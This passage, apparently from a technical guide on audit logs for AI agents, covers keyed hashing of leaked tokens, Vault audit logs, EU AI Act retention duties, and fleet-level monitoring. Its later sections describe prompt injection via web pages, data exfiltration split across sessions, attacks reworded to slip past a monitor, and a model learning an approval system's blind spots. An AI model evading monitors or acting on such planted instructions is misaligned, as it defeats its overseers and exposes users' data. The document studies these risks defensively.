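| Random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |
| 30 random letters and digits | 5.9 × 10⁵³ | 1.9 × 10³⁷ years |

The last row matches the OAuth token format that GitHub (2021) introduced, which has about 178 bits of randomness. Faster hardware would not make tokens like these practical to guess. A million such machines would still need about 10¹⁶ years for the 128-bit token.

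A hash protects a value only if the value is hard to guess, however long it is. In April, GitHub (2026) began replacing its 40-character installation tokens with ones of about 520 characters. Much of the new token is ordinary data that a thief might guess, such as which app it belongs to. A hash of the token is still safe because the token also contains a digital signature, which an outsider can't produce without GitHub's signing key.

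The change could also stop a company from tracing leaked tokens. GitHub warns that patterns such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` may not match the new tokens. A gateway that uses that pattern to find tokens in commands could miss a new token, and would then neither remove it nor store its hash.

People choose passwords that are easy to remember, so thieves start guessing from lists of common words and endings. Anyone with a staff directory can guess an email address even more easily. A plain hash of either one hides very little from a determined reader.

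### How a keyed hash works

HMAC, the standard keyed hash, mixes a secret key into the calculation. A thief who has the log but not the key can't test any guesses, even for a six-digit code. The formula is:

```text
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here *m* is the value to protect, *K* is the secret key and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. *K′* is the key padded with zeros to the length of one hash block, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. The program hashes a longer key first, then pads the result. ⊕ is "exclusive or", which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. `ipad` and `opad` are fixed strings that repeat the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, respectively.

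The program hashes the value together with one variant of the key, then hashes the result together with a second variant. With SHA-256, the simpler formula H(K ‖ m) would let someone who had seen one result compute valid results for certain longer texts without knowing the key.

The key has to be long and random. Otherwise, an employee who knew their own token could find its fingerprint in the log and try keys until one produced that fingerprint.

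### HashiCorp Vault's audit log

By default, Vault records the requests it receives and the responses it sends, but replaces most text values with an HMAC-SHA256 fingerprint. HashiCorp's */sys/audit-hash* describes how an investigator computes the fingerprint of a known value. The investigator sends the value to Vault and names the audit device, which is the file or other destination that receives the log:

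```text
POST /v1/sys/audit-hash/example-audit
{ "input": "my-secret-vault" }

Response:
{ "hash": "hmac-sha256:08ba35..." }
```

The investigator then searches that device's log for the returned text. A match in the `client_token` field means somebody made the request with the leaked token. Because Vault also hashes responses, the same method works for a leaked database password that Vault stores. Matches in responses show which people and programs fetched the password and so could have leaked it.

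Vault leaves some values readable in its audit log. A sample entry in HashiCorp's *Audit Log Notes* hides the token and accessor but shows the username and the names of the access policies, which investigators need. Vault also doesn't hash numbers, so a PIN sent as `4821` appears in the log, while one sent as the string `"4821"` is replaced by a fingerprint. The request headers that Vault records are also unhashed by default. Administrators can exempt chosen fields from hashing or turn it off altogether, as HashiCorp's *Vault Audit Log 3 methods to un Hash* explains.

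Vault rejects a request that it can't log to at least one audit device, so most successful actions leave an entry. But HashiCorp's *Audit logging* lists system functions that Vault never audits. One of them seals Vault, which makes all its secrets unavailable until administrators unlock it. A thief with a powerful enough token could seal Vault without leaving an entry.

Software faults can also leave secrets unhashed. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2024-18* (2024) reports that a Vault update removed the hashing of tokens and accessors, so several versions wrote them to the audit log as plain text. HashiCorp told customers to install a corrected version, review their logs and replace any exposed credentials. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62705* (2025) describes a fault in OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, that left some binary data unhashed. The fault came from Vault's original code and still affected Vault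 version 1.20.4. Responders should therefore search old Vault logs for the leaked token itself as well as its fingerprint. If the token itself appears, it could also have leaked from the log.

### What fingerprints cost

**Equal values stay linkable.** A token always has the same fingerprint under one key, which makes the search possible. But anyone who can read the log can also see that two events involved the same value, even without the key. If forty accounts share a password fingerprint, the reader can conclude that they share a password, probably a default one.

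**Changing the HMAC key breaks searches that span the change.** If the company replaces its key every January, the same token has a different fingerprint each year. Responders need the old keys to search old events, so each fingerprint should have a label identifying the key that produced it. In Vault, disabling an audit device makes it impossible to compute fingerprints that match its existing entries. Re-enabling the device creates a new key instead of restoring the old one. An administrator who switches a device off and on to fix a fault could make years of entries unsearchable by token.

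**Anyone who can use the key can test guesses.** HashiCorp acknowledges that its hash function can reveal whether a given text appears in the log. An employee with access to both the function and the log could try every six-digit code in under 17 minutes at a thousand requests a second. Vault would log these requests, because the function isn't on its list of unaudited ones. A stolen copy of the key would be worse, because the thief could test guesses faster on another computer.

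**Any change in formatting changes the fingerprint**, including a trailing line break, the word `Bearer` in front or a different encoding. The program should therefore extract the token before hashing it. Responders who have only the token can't match it to a hash of the whole command. But the program can extract only the tokens it recognises, so a secret that the redaction filter misses also has no fingerprint.

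Keyed hashes also make it harder for companies to cooperate. Two companies that both find a stolen token can compare plain SHA-256 hashes without sending each other the token. With HMAC, they would have to agree on a shared key first.

A plain hash is good enough for long random tokens and easier to search than an HMAC. A company should use HMAC for passwords, codes, email addresses and anything else someone might guess, or when it can't tell in advance what a field will contain. Only the gateway or central log should have the key, because if every laptop had a copy, every employee could test guesses.

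### Text previews beside hashes

Some agent logs store a hash next to part of the original text. For example, forge_sandbox, a software library for running agents' code in isolation, logs a SHA-256 hash of the code and its first 500 characters, after a redaction filter. Its *audit.rs* file includes the promise "never raw code in logs", but if a script is shorter than 500 characters, the log contains all of it except what the filter removes.

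The library also stores a plain hash of each tool call's arguments. If the tool is `void_invoice` and the only argument is an invoice number, a reader who knows the format can recover the number by trying all 100,000 possibilities.

ToolRoute's *How to Audit MCP Tool Calls for Compliance* (2026), a gateway vendor's guide, recommends keeping the first eight characters of an API key and hashing the rest, so that responders can recognise the key. This reveals little about a long random key. But if a developer applied the same rule to the password `winter-42`, the log would show `winter-4`, leaving a thief only one character to guess.

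A preview and a hash together can reveal more than either does alone. WorkOS stores a plain hash of the tool's full input beside its command previews. If a preview cuts off only the last four characters of a key, a thief has about 15 million endings to try. Without the hash, the thief would have to try them on the provider's system, where repeated failures might attract attention. With the hash, a thief who can work out the rest of the input can test every ending in about 15 milliseconds without contacting the provider. To prevent this, the proxy that receives events from the laptops could apply HMAC to each hash before storing it. The laptops still wouldn't need the HMAC key.

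### Searching for a leaked token

Once the company has revoked the billing key, the full search goes as follows.

1. **Copy the exact string.** Responders remove quotation marks, line breaks and words such as `Bearer`, and keep the key in a restricted place. A command like GitHub's can leave the key in the computer's command history, so they should clear that afterwards.
2. **Calculate every fingerprint.** The company's own log needs one for each HMAC key it used while the billing key was valid. If the leaked credential is a Vault token, responders need one for each audit device. They also have to search every device's log, because HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that a request can succeed when only one of several devices recorded it.
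3. **Find the matching events.** The search should start on the day the provider issued the key, because the leak may be much older than its discovery. It should include failed and denied calls, since a thief may test what a key allows.
4. **List the affected sessions, servers, users and clients.** Responders then read the other events in those sessions, including calls made with different credentials. If one session leaked the billing key through its output, it may have leaked other secrets in the same way.
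5. **Compare the results with the provider's log.** If the provider lists 240 calls with the key and the gateway recorded 236 of them, responders have to explain the other four. Network addresses and times may show whether they came from a thief or from one of the company's own agents.
6. **Follow anything the unexplained calls created.** This includes new user accounts, scheduled jobs and especially new tokens.

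Tokens created with a stolen token are easy to miss because they have different fingerprints. *What is a true way to work with vault audit logs?* (S K, 2019), a post on a Vault discussion forum, asks how to use the audit log if someone steals an administrator's token and creates another one with it. Vault returns the new token in its response to the request, and the log records a fingerprint in place of the token. An investigator can search for this fingerprint, then repeat the process for any tokens created with the second one. The company also has to revoke each of these tokens.

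A fingerprint identifies the token but not the person who used it. If malicious software uses an employee's token on the employee's own laptop, the events may look the same as the employee's work. The log can show that someone listed the invoices, but not whether they kept a copy. If the provider doesn't record which token was used for each call, or has already deleted its old entries, the company can't rule out that a thief used the token.

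## How long should the log be kept, and who may read it?

An investigator can search only the events the company has kept. In the example record, an employee activated the month-end job on 14 April 2026, and one of the job's agents voided the invoice on 3 October. If the company deleted events after 180 days, it would delete the original record of that activation on 11 October, six days after the customer complained. The example record avoids this problem by repeating in every event who activated the job, when and why.

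The log shows what named employees did and which customers they dealt with, so keeping all of it forever raises privacy concerns. The law restricts how long a company may keep personal data, and it also sets a minimum retention period for logs from some AI systems. Within those limits, the company has to choose how long to keep the log.

### The EU AI Act's rules on logs

The EU AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems. Some apply to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and others apply to deployers, which use one in their work.

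*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which fields serve the law's purposes. Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering.

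Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a legal commentary from datenschutz notizen. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, also only for logs under their control. If a lender uses a credit-scoring agent that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have the only logs, so the lender should have a contract that lets it download them. Banks and other financial institutions that already have to keep records under EU financial law must keep these logs as part of those records.

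Six months is only a minimum. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it, particularly data protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with a high-risk use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses, and gives 2 August 2026 as the original date.
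- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device.

The rules apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as such a change, so an older agent could lose its exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

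### Why most office and coding agents fall outside these rules

Most office and coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, because voiding invoices, writing code or arranging meetings is not normally a high-risk use. The Omnibus also clarifies that AI used only for automation or convenience is not a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The same agent can become high-risk if its purpose changes, for example if the personnel department starts using it to filter job applications. The company could then become the provider and have to build in suitable logging. It might get no help from the original vendor, because under the Omnibus a vendor doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

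Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the EU's AI supervisor, can also order an operator to keep all data the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which is true of many agents from large AI companies. A vendor that received such an order would have to suspend its usual deletion schedule for that data.

### Draft standards and official guidance

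Standards bodies are writing the technical detail that the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970, covers logging in AI systems. An organisation that follows it has to choose which events to log based on risk, identify its privacy and security requirements, document its retention policy, and specify what the system does when the log's memory is full. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This uncertainty is a good reason to review the list of recorded fields regularly, though it does little to justify storing everything.

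*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final in early June. The international one had reached its final draft. The European one, EN 18229-1, was open for comment, and BSI, the British standards body, published its version as *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Both the international and European standards will be voluntary. But once the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act.

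In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of AI agents. The center asked how organisations can log agents' actions verifiably and link each action to the person who authorised it. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, so it creates no duties.

| Document | Latest known status | Legal effect |
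|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force | Binding wherever EU data protection law covers the personal data in a log |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Adopted, with effect from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, June 2026 | Voluntary |
| EN 18229-1 | Draft for comment, May 2026 | Voluntary, but may later help a provider show compliance |
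| NIST concept paper | Proposal, February 2026 | None |

### What products keep

GitHub lets the owners of an enterprise account view the last 180 days of agent activity. This view alone would fall just short of the Act's six-month minimum for a high-risk system, since six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. A company that needs a longer record has to copy the events to its own storage before they disappear from view, then set its own deletion date and access rules for the copy.

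A 30-day log would be useful for faults that somebody notices quickly. If a platform kept the October events for only 30 days, they would be gone by 2 November, but a customer who checks invoices once a quarter might not complain until January. A buyer should also ask which copy of the log a retention period covers. Elastic's 30-day limit, for example, applies only to the files on laptops.

The retention period must cover the time until somebody notices a problem, plus the time needed to find and export the events. A written policy doesn't guarantee that events are kept that long. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question. A company can test this by trying to retrieve an event from the first week of the retention period, with all its fields.

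### A log of agents is also a log of employees

The example record contains the employee's identifier, the time and whether the employee was present. A manager could use a few weeks of these records to estimate when somebody starts work, takes breaks and goes home. The log would be poor evidence of how well they work, because an employee who runs a dozen agents badly may produce far more records than a colleague who runs one well. The log can also contain customers' personal data, for example if the `target` of an email tool is the recipient's address.

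Under the GDPR, a company has to decide why it collects personal data, tell the people concerned, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, so it can't simply use a security log for staff appraisals. It also has to delete or anonymize the data once it no longer needs to identify people. datenschutz notizen points out that the AI Act's six-month minimum helps a company justify keeping logs for that long. The minimum doesn't apply to an ordinary office agent, so the company needs another reason to keep that agent's logs, such as investigating security incidents or answering customers' complaints.

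The European Commission's text of Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. For other agents, it is still sensible to explain the log to staff, and the GDPR normally requires this if the log contains their personal data.

A written list of purposes is easier to enforce if users must select one in the search tool before each search. The list might include incident investigations, customer complaints and tests of faulty agents, but not attendance checks. The company should also decide in advance what happens if a security investigation reveals misconduct by an employee, so that the decision isn't left to whoever finds it.

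### Who may read which events

appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises providers to define who can access logs and under what conditions. A company with many agents could divide access like this:

| Reader | Access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Events from their own agents | None |
| Engineer who runs a tool server | Tool, outcome and duration, without names | Only for that server |
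| Security analyst | All events, with pseudonyms instead of names | A stated purpose |
| Investigator | Names, and the restricted store of full text | A case number and a second person's approval |
| Line manager | Totals for large teams | No individual events |
| Outside auditor | Selected events and proofs that they are unchanged | A time limit |

Companies may overlook employees' access to the log. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person who delegates a task should be able to see what the agent did with that authority and contest the result. An employee may also be the first to notice an event that makes no sense, such as a job they never activated. To protect customers' data, employees should see only the details they already have permission to view.

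Every search should create its own event that records who searched, why, the search terms and the number of results. A sudden export of 50,000 events or repeated searches for one colleague would then be visible. The search terms can also be sensitive, since a search for an employee's name may reveal that the employee is under investigation. Responders should search for a leaked token by its fingerprint or credential identifier, because the access log could store the token if they typed it into the search box.

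Someone who doesn't read the audit log should also review these access records. The company could send the records to its data protection officer or internal auditors, and keep them in storage that the log's administrators can't change.

### Pseudonyms

A pseudonym replaces a person's identifier with another value, and the company stores the link between the two separately. An analyst can still see that one person's agents made 300 failed calls without learning who the person is. If the calls look suspicious, an investigator with permission can look up the name.

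The replacement has to cover every field in the event. In the example record, `u-2093` appears as the user, at the start of the delegation chain and as the person who activated the job. Names can also appear inside other fields, such as an employee's login name in a file path.

Staff identifiers are easy to guess, so pseudonyms made by hashing them need a keyed hash. A random pseudonym with a separate lookup table also works, with the advantage that the company can delete an employee's row once their events reach a certain age, without affecting anyone else.

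Pseudonyms don't make the log anonymous. If only one person in the finance team works on Saturdays, colleagues can probably identify that person from the timestamps. Changing everyone's pseudonym each month makes this harder, but it also hides behaviour that develops slowly. The GDPR still applies as long as the company can link pseudonyms to people.

### Deleting data from a tamper-evident log

A company can delete old events from a hash chain and still verify the rest. In the three-event chain described earlier, the company could delete events 1 and 2 but keep the hash `7c09`. An auditor who noted the final hash, `e2b6`, can still verify event 3, because that hash covers only event 3 and `7c09`. The company should log the deletion, as it does when it removes a secret, and record the dates covered and the rule applied.

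Removing one person's data from the middle of the log is harder, because changing an event breaks the chain. A company can get around this by destroying an encryption key:

1. Before storing an event, the program encrypts its personal fields with a key that it uses for only one person and one month.
2. The program calculates the event's hash from the encrypted version.
3. When the company has to erase the data, it destroys every copy of the key.
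4. The encrypted fields stay in the log and the hashes still match, but nobody can read the fields.

A company with 1,000 employees would need 12,000 keys a year, which would take up less than 400 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. An event that concerns both an employee and a customer needs a separate key for each, so that the company can erase the customer's details and keep the employee's.

The program has to encrypt the text before hashing it, because a hash of the original text would let somebody test guesses about it even after the company destroyed the key. Searchable fingerprints create a similar problem, and they also continue to link events after the key is destroyed.

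Destroying the key also doesn't remove readable copies outside the log. A backup of the key would make the data readable again, so key backups have to expire soon after the original keys. But with fewer backups, a technical fault is more likely to make part of the log unreadable.

The GDPR doesn't mention key destruction, so a company should take legal advice before relying on it as erasure. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when a company needs the data for a legal claim. Destroying a key is irreversible, so the company should first check whether any dispute, investigation or official order requires the data.

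### The arguments for longer and shorter retention

A company can't recover an event after deleting it, and it may need that event months or years later. Some of the agent incidents of 2026 came to light only months after they began, and most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian retested after four years still worked. A six-month log won't include the previous run of a yearly job, so there is nothing to compare the latest run with. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can fine a provider it supervises up to five years after an infringement ends, and a provider that deleted its logs after six months might have little evidence to defend itself with.

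However, a company can't undo a leak, and each additional year of events gives an intruder more information about employees and customers. It also gives managers more opportunity to misuse that information. Almost any data might one day be useful, so that possibility can't justify keeping all of it under a law that requires a specific need. Long retention also affects far more people than it helps, since most events never become part of an investigation.

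The case for long retention is strongest for short, structured events. The case for deletion is strongest for full text and for names. Tiered retention therefore removes the most sensitive parts first. One possible schedule for the billing agents would be:

| Tier | Content | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Commands and results from high-risk tools, in the restricted store | 60 days |
| Named events | All the fields in the example record | 13 months |
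| Pseudonymous events | The same events, after the company has destroyed the link to the employee | 3 years |

These periods are illustrative. A thirteen-month period lets an investigator compare this year's closing of the accounts with last year's. The third tier keeps the `credential_id`, so responders can still find out which agents used a key that leaked two years ago. If the pseudonymous events can still identify someone, the company needs a reason to keep them for the full three years.

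If the customer complained after two days, the investigator would have the full record. After four months, the commands and results would be gone, but the event would still show the employee, the agent and the rule that allowed the call. After 18 months, the log would still show which agent voided the invoice and when, but not on whose authority.

Some records need to be kept longer. The company should keep the record of a scheduled job's activation until the events from the job's last run expire. During an investigation, it should suspend deletion of records from the relevant sessions. If an agent is a high-risk system, the six-month minimum applies to its automatically generated logs, so 60 days may be too short for the full text.

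The schedule fails if somebody discovers after a year that a web page had planted instructions in an agent's input, because the page's text would be gone. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the full text longer when an agent moves money or deletes data than when it only reads.

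## Why are labels on single actions not enough to understand a fleet?

The example record of the voided invoice labels the call as allowed by a policy rule. Many logs add other labels, for example that an agent performed the action or that the tool is destructive. Software can act on a label in milliseconds, and an analyst can use labels to sort a long list of events. But a label describes only one call, and many calls that are each harmless can cause harm together.

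### Who assigns the labels

The simplest label marks an event as an agent's work. GitHub sets `actor_is_agent` to true on every agent event in its audit log, so a company can separate its agents' code changes from its employees'. The label doesn't help the company find bad changes among the agents' work, because it is true for all of them.

The developer of an MCP server can give each tool a display name and four annotations that describe what the tool can do. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains what the annotations mean and how a client might use them.

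| Annotation | Default | Meaning when true | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool changes nothing | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | True | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | True | The tool deals with outside systems | Check the output for planted instructions |

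By default, a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. The specification calls all four annotations "hints" because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so clients must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. A company can base rules on the annotations of its own internal servers, but those of an unknown server are informational at best. Even accurate annotations don't vary by call, so a tool that runs arbitrary commands has the same ones whether the agent uses it to list a folder or erase one.

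A risk class can depend on the particular call. Some companies may assign it by a fixed rule, such as "every payment is high-risk". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) instead proposes a classifier that reads the internal signals of the agent's model before a tool call and estimates the call's risk. If the risk is high, the system could block the call, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

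*What to Log for AI Agent Activity* (Ben Naim, 2026), a security vendor's guide, recommends labelling data by sensitivity when an agent reads it, because a central catalogue may not yet show a column's latest classification. It also recommends logging every verdict (allow, deny or flag) with the rule behind it, so that investigators can find cases where someone overrode a control.

These labels are most useful for stopping a harmful call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues argue that the time to decide whether to allow a tool call is when the agent makes it, because identity, intent, permission and policy must all be considered together at that point. But they also list the lack of "aggregation bounds", or limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls, as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

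### Two hundred sessions under the limit

Suppose the company with the voided invoices also has agents that answer customers' questions. Their `get_customer` tool returns one customer's record, and the gateway lets each session read up to 100 records. One Saturday, 200 sessions each read 50 different records, and no two sessions read the same one. Every event is correctly labeled "read", "allowed" and "low risk", but together the sessions have read 10,000 of the company's 12,000 customer records.

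The limit of 100 records per session couldn't prevent this, because 200 sessions can together read 20,000 records, and whoever controls the agents can always start more.

An analyst may or may not notice, depending on how they group the events. The sessions in the following table belong to 40 employees with five sessions each, and all go through one client. On a normal Saturday, the whole fleet reads about 600 different records.

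| Events grouped by | Result | Does it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single events) | One permitted read | No |
| Customer record | One read per record | No |
| Session | 50 records per session | No, because the limit is 100 |
| User | 250 records per user | Only in comparison with what each user normally reads |
| Client | 10,000 records through one client | Yes |
| Tool and day | 10,000 records instead of about 600 | Yes |

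To produce the last row, the log needs the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the `target`, which here is the customer number. The session, user and client fields then show who was involved. The analyst has to count different records, not calls:

```text
records read = | R1 ∪ R2 ∪ … ∪ R200 |
```

R1 is the set of records that session 1 read, R2 is the set that session 2 read, and so on. The symbol ∪ merges the sets, so a record in several sets counts once, and the bars give the size of the result. If every session had read the same 50 records, the answer would be 50, although the log would still contain 10,000 calls. If a log leaves out all arguments, as Solace's does, a reader can't tell whether the sessions read the same records or different ones. Logging a keyed hash of the customer number would be enough to tell.

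Some tools return many records at once. If each session had fetched its 50 records with one search, the log would contain only 200 events, fewer than on a quiet morning. Ben Naim recommends recording the number of rows and bytes for each data access. In his example, an agent reads a sensitive table in the morning and copies all of it in the afternoon, which produces two similar events with very different byte counts. A row count still can't show whether two searches returned the same rows.

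A gateway could have stopped the reading partway if it had kept a count for the whole fleet. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a check as a function that runs before every action:

```text
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

*A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of steps it has taken so far, *s\** is the action it proposes, and Σ is information that all the agents' checks share. The result is the probability that the action would violate a policy. With a fleet limit of 2,000 different records a day, Σ would include the running total, and the gateway would deny access to any new record once the total reached 2,000. The verdict would still be a label on one call, but it would depend on activity in other sessions. Such a limit could prevent an employee's agent from answering a customer because other people's agents had used up the allowance.

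### Rate, order, sharing and coordination

Each of the 10,000 record reads is normal, but the **rate**, 10,000 in one day, isn't. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a similar example, in which a user asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases. A company needs to know the normal rate to recognise an abnormal one, so Ben Naim suggests keeping at least 30 days of events readily searchable.

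Order matters when one action can influence the next. Suppose a session reads a web page, opens a private file and sends an email. Instructions planted in the page could have made the agent send the file to an attacker. If the agent sent the email before reading the page, the page can't have caused it, but the tools and their labels are the same in both cases. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". According to Model Context Protocol, users often combine tools from several servers, so this risk depends on the whole session rather than any one server.

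The steps can also be spread over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes how a sensitive value can lose its label this way. One session reads a secret setting, a second summarises it in a neutral weekly digest, and a third sends out the digest as an attachment that nothing marks as sensitive. An investigator has to connect the three sessions through the files that one wrote and the next read.

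*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the overall outcome. OpenAI adds that, over a long task, a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and get around it. The company restored limited access after adding several safeguards, including monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Checks on single actions were therefore insufficient even for a developer with unusually good access to its own agents, though this case doesn't establish how well the new monitoring works.

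**Sharing** means that separate sessions use the same resource or destination. If the agents of forty employees each email one file to the same outside address, each employee's history contains one unremarkable email. Grouping the emails by recipient shows all forty together. Sharing can also cause problems by accident. After a complaint, one agent might issue a customer a credit while another sends a refund, so the customer is paid twice. Both actions are permitted and correctly labelled, so the conflict appears only when someone groups them by customer or invoice.

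**Coordination** goes further, because the sessions follow a common plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three other AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of using those exchanges to improve their own models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers could reach, so the scale becomes clear only when someone recognises that the accounts belong together.

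However, agents can behave alike without a shared plan. Agents that run on one model may all make the same mistake, and scheduled jobs often start at the same minute. An analyst can use the `agent` field to test this. If every strange session ran version 14 and none ran version 13, a faulty update is a more likely explanation than an attacker.

### Events that should exist but don't

If an event never happened, there is no log entry to label. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for voids above 500 euros. A void of 2,000 euros with no matching approval is a problem, even though the event for the void may look normal. Sometimes the missing event is a tool call. *Beyond the Black Box* treats failure to use a required tool as a separate kind of error, for example when an agent grants a refund without checking that the customer paid.

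A whole session can be missing too. If the month-end job left no events in September, someone may have switched it off, it may have crashed before its first call, or its events may not have reached the log. To find such gaps, the company has to compare the log with a list of what should have happened, such as the job schedule and the approval rules.

### Studies of summaries, whole sessions and cross-session monitoring

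Sumers and colleagues describe a method that Anthropic used as one of its safeguards when it launched Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024. The usual approach was to score each interaction with a classifier and add up the scores for each user. This works badly for click farms, because the sum of many harmless scores doesn't reveal what the clicks were for. The new method keeps a description of each interaction instead:

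1. A language model summarises each interaction, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent and any real-world effects.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm.
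3. A person reads the reports that suggest harm, then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures don't measure how many click farms the system finds. The team described the second-stage reports as highly reliable but published no detection rate for them. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically listed. Because the reports usually cover one user, finding a pattern across 40 employees would require another level of grouping. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, for finding patterns across many users.

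Azarafrooz tested monitoring across sessions on a benchmark of 54 synthetic scenarios, each with many sessions. There are 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work, and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals. The same language model judged every scenario in three ways. It read each session separately, read all the messages in one list, and read only the 50 messages that a ranking program had scored highest. In a harder version of the attacks, a second model had reworded suspicious sessions so that each looked innocent on its own.

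| What the model read | Attacks found | Attacks found, harder version | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All messages together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-scoring messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

In the easier version, the model found every attack when it read sessions separately, so the wider views reduced false alarms but didn't find anything new. When it read everything at once, it missed three attacks that it had found by reading sessions separately. Every scenario fitted within the model's input limit, so it seems to have overlooked those attacks among the harmless messages. Choosing what the model read helped more than giving it everything.

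The harder version was unfair to separate reading, because the second model kept rewording sessions until that same judge stopped flagging them or the attempts ran out. The paper gives both 12 and 14 as the number of fully disguised attacks. All three methods used models from one family, and Azarafrooz works for a company in this field. He presents the benchmark as a first look at the problem, not a ranking of products.

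These tests used users' messages, not audit events, and Azarafrooz argues that messages are the better source. The argument treats an attack as a chain in which the attacker's goal *G* shapes the prompt *P*, the prompt leads to the execution *E*, and the execution produces the log *L*. Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any:

```text
I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)
```

I(G; P) measures how much the prompt reveals about the goal. The inequality holds for such a chain, but real agents don't always follow one. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page, the goal enters through a tool result and may never appear in the user's prompt. The log also shows what succeeded, which a prompt can't show. Where prompts are available, it is best to use them together with the log.

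In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor configurations within single sessions. They built about 6,200 transcripts with two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In the other, a tool result contains planted instructions. The table shows three of the configurations, all with the same underlying model.

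| What the monitor read and judged | AUC, split-up tasks | Recall, split-up tasks | Flagged at the right time, split-up tasks | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only, judging the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole session so far, judging the intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole session so far, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |

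AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful session higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The recall figures were measured with false alarms on up to 10% of harmless sessions, which would be a lot of false alarms in a large fleet.

Giving a monitor the whole session helps only if the monitor also assesses the right thing. Access to the whole session raised recall on split-up tasks from 78% to 96%. But with planted instructions, the monitor that assessed the intent of the tasks did no better than chance, even with the full session. The version that assessed the agent's current action in light of the earlier steps worked well on both attacks.

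The monitors were much worse at timing. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag between those points counts as timely. On split-up tasks, the best configuration flagged in time in only half of the harmful sessions, and in most of the rest it flagged too early. The 17% in the table partly reflects a technicality, since that monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. Many monitors also flagged sessions in which the agent had refused the harmful request.

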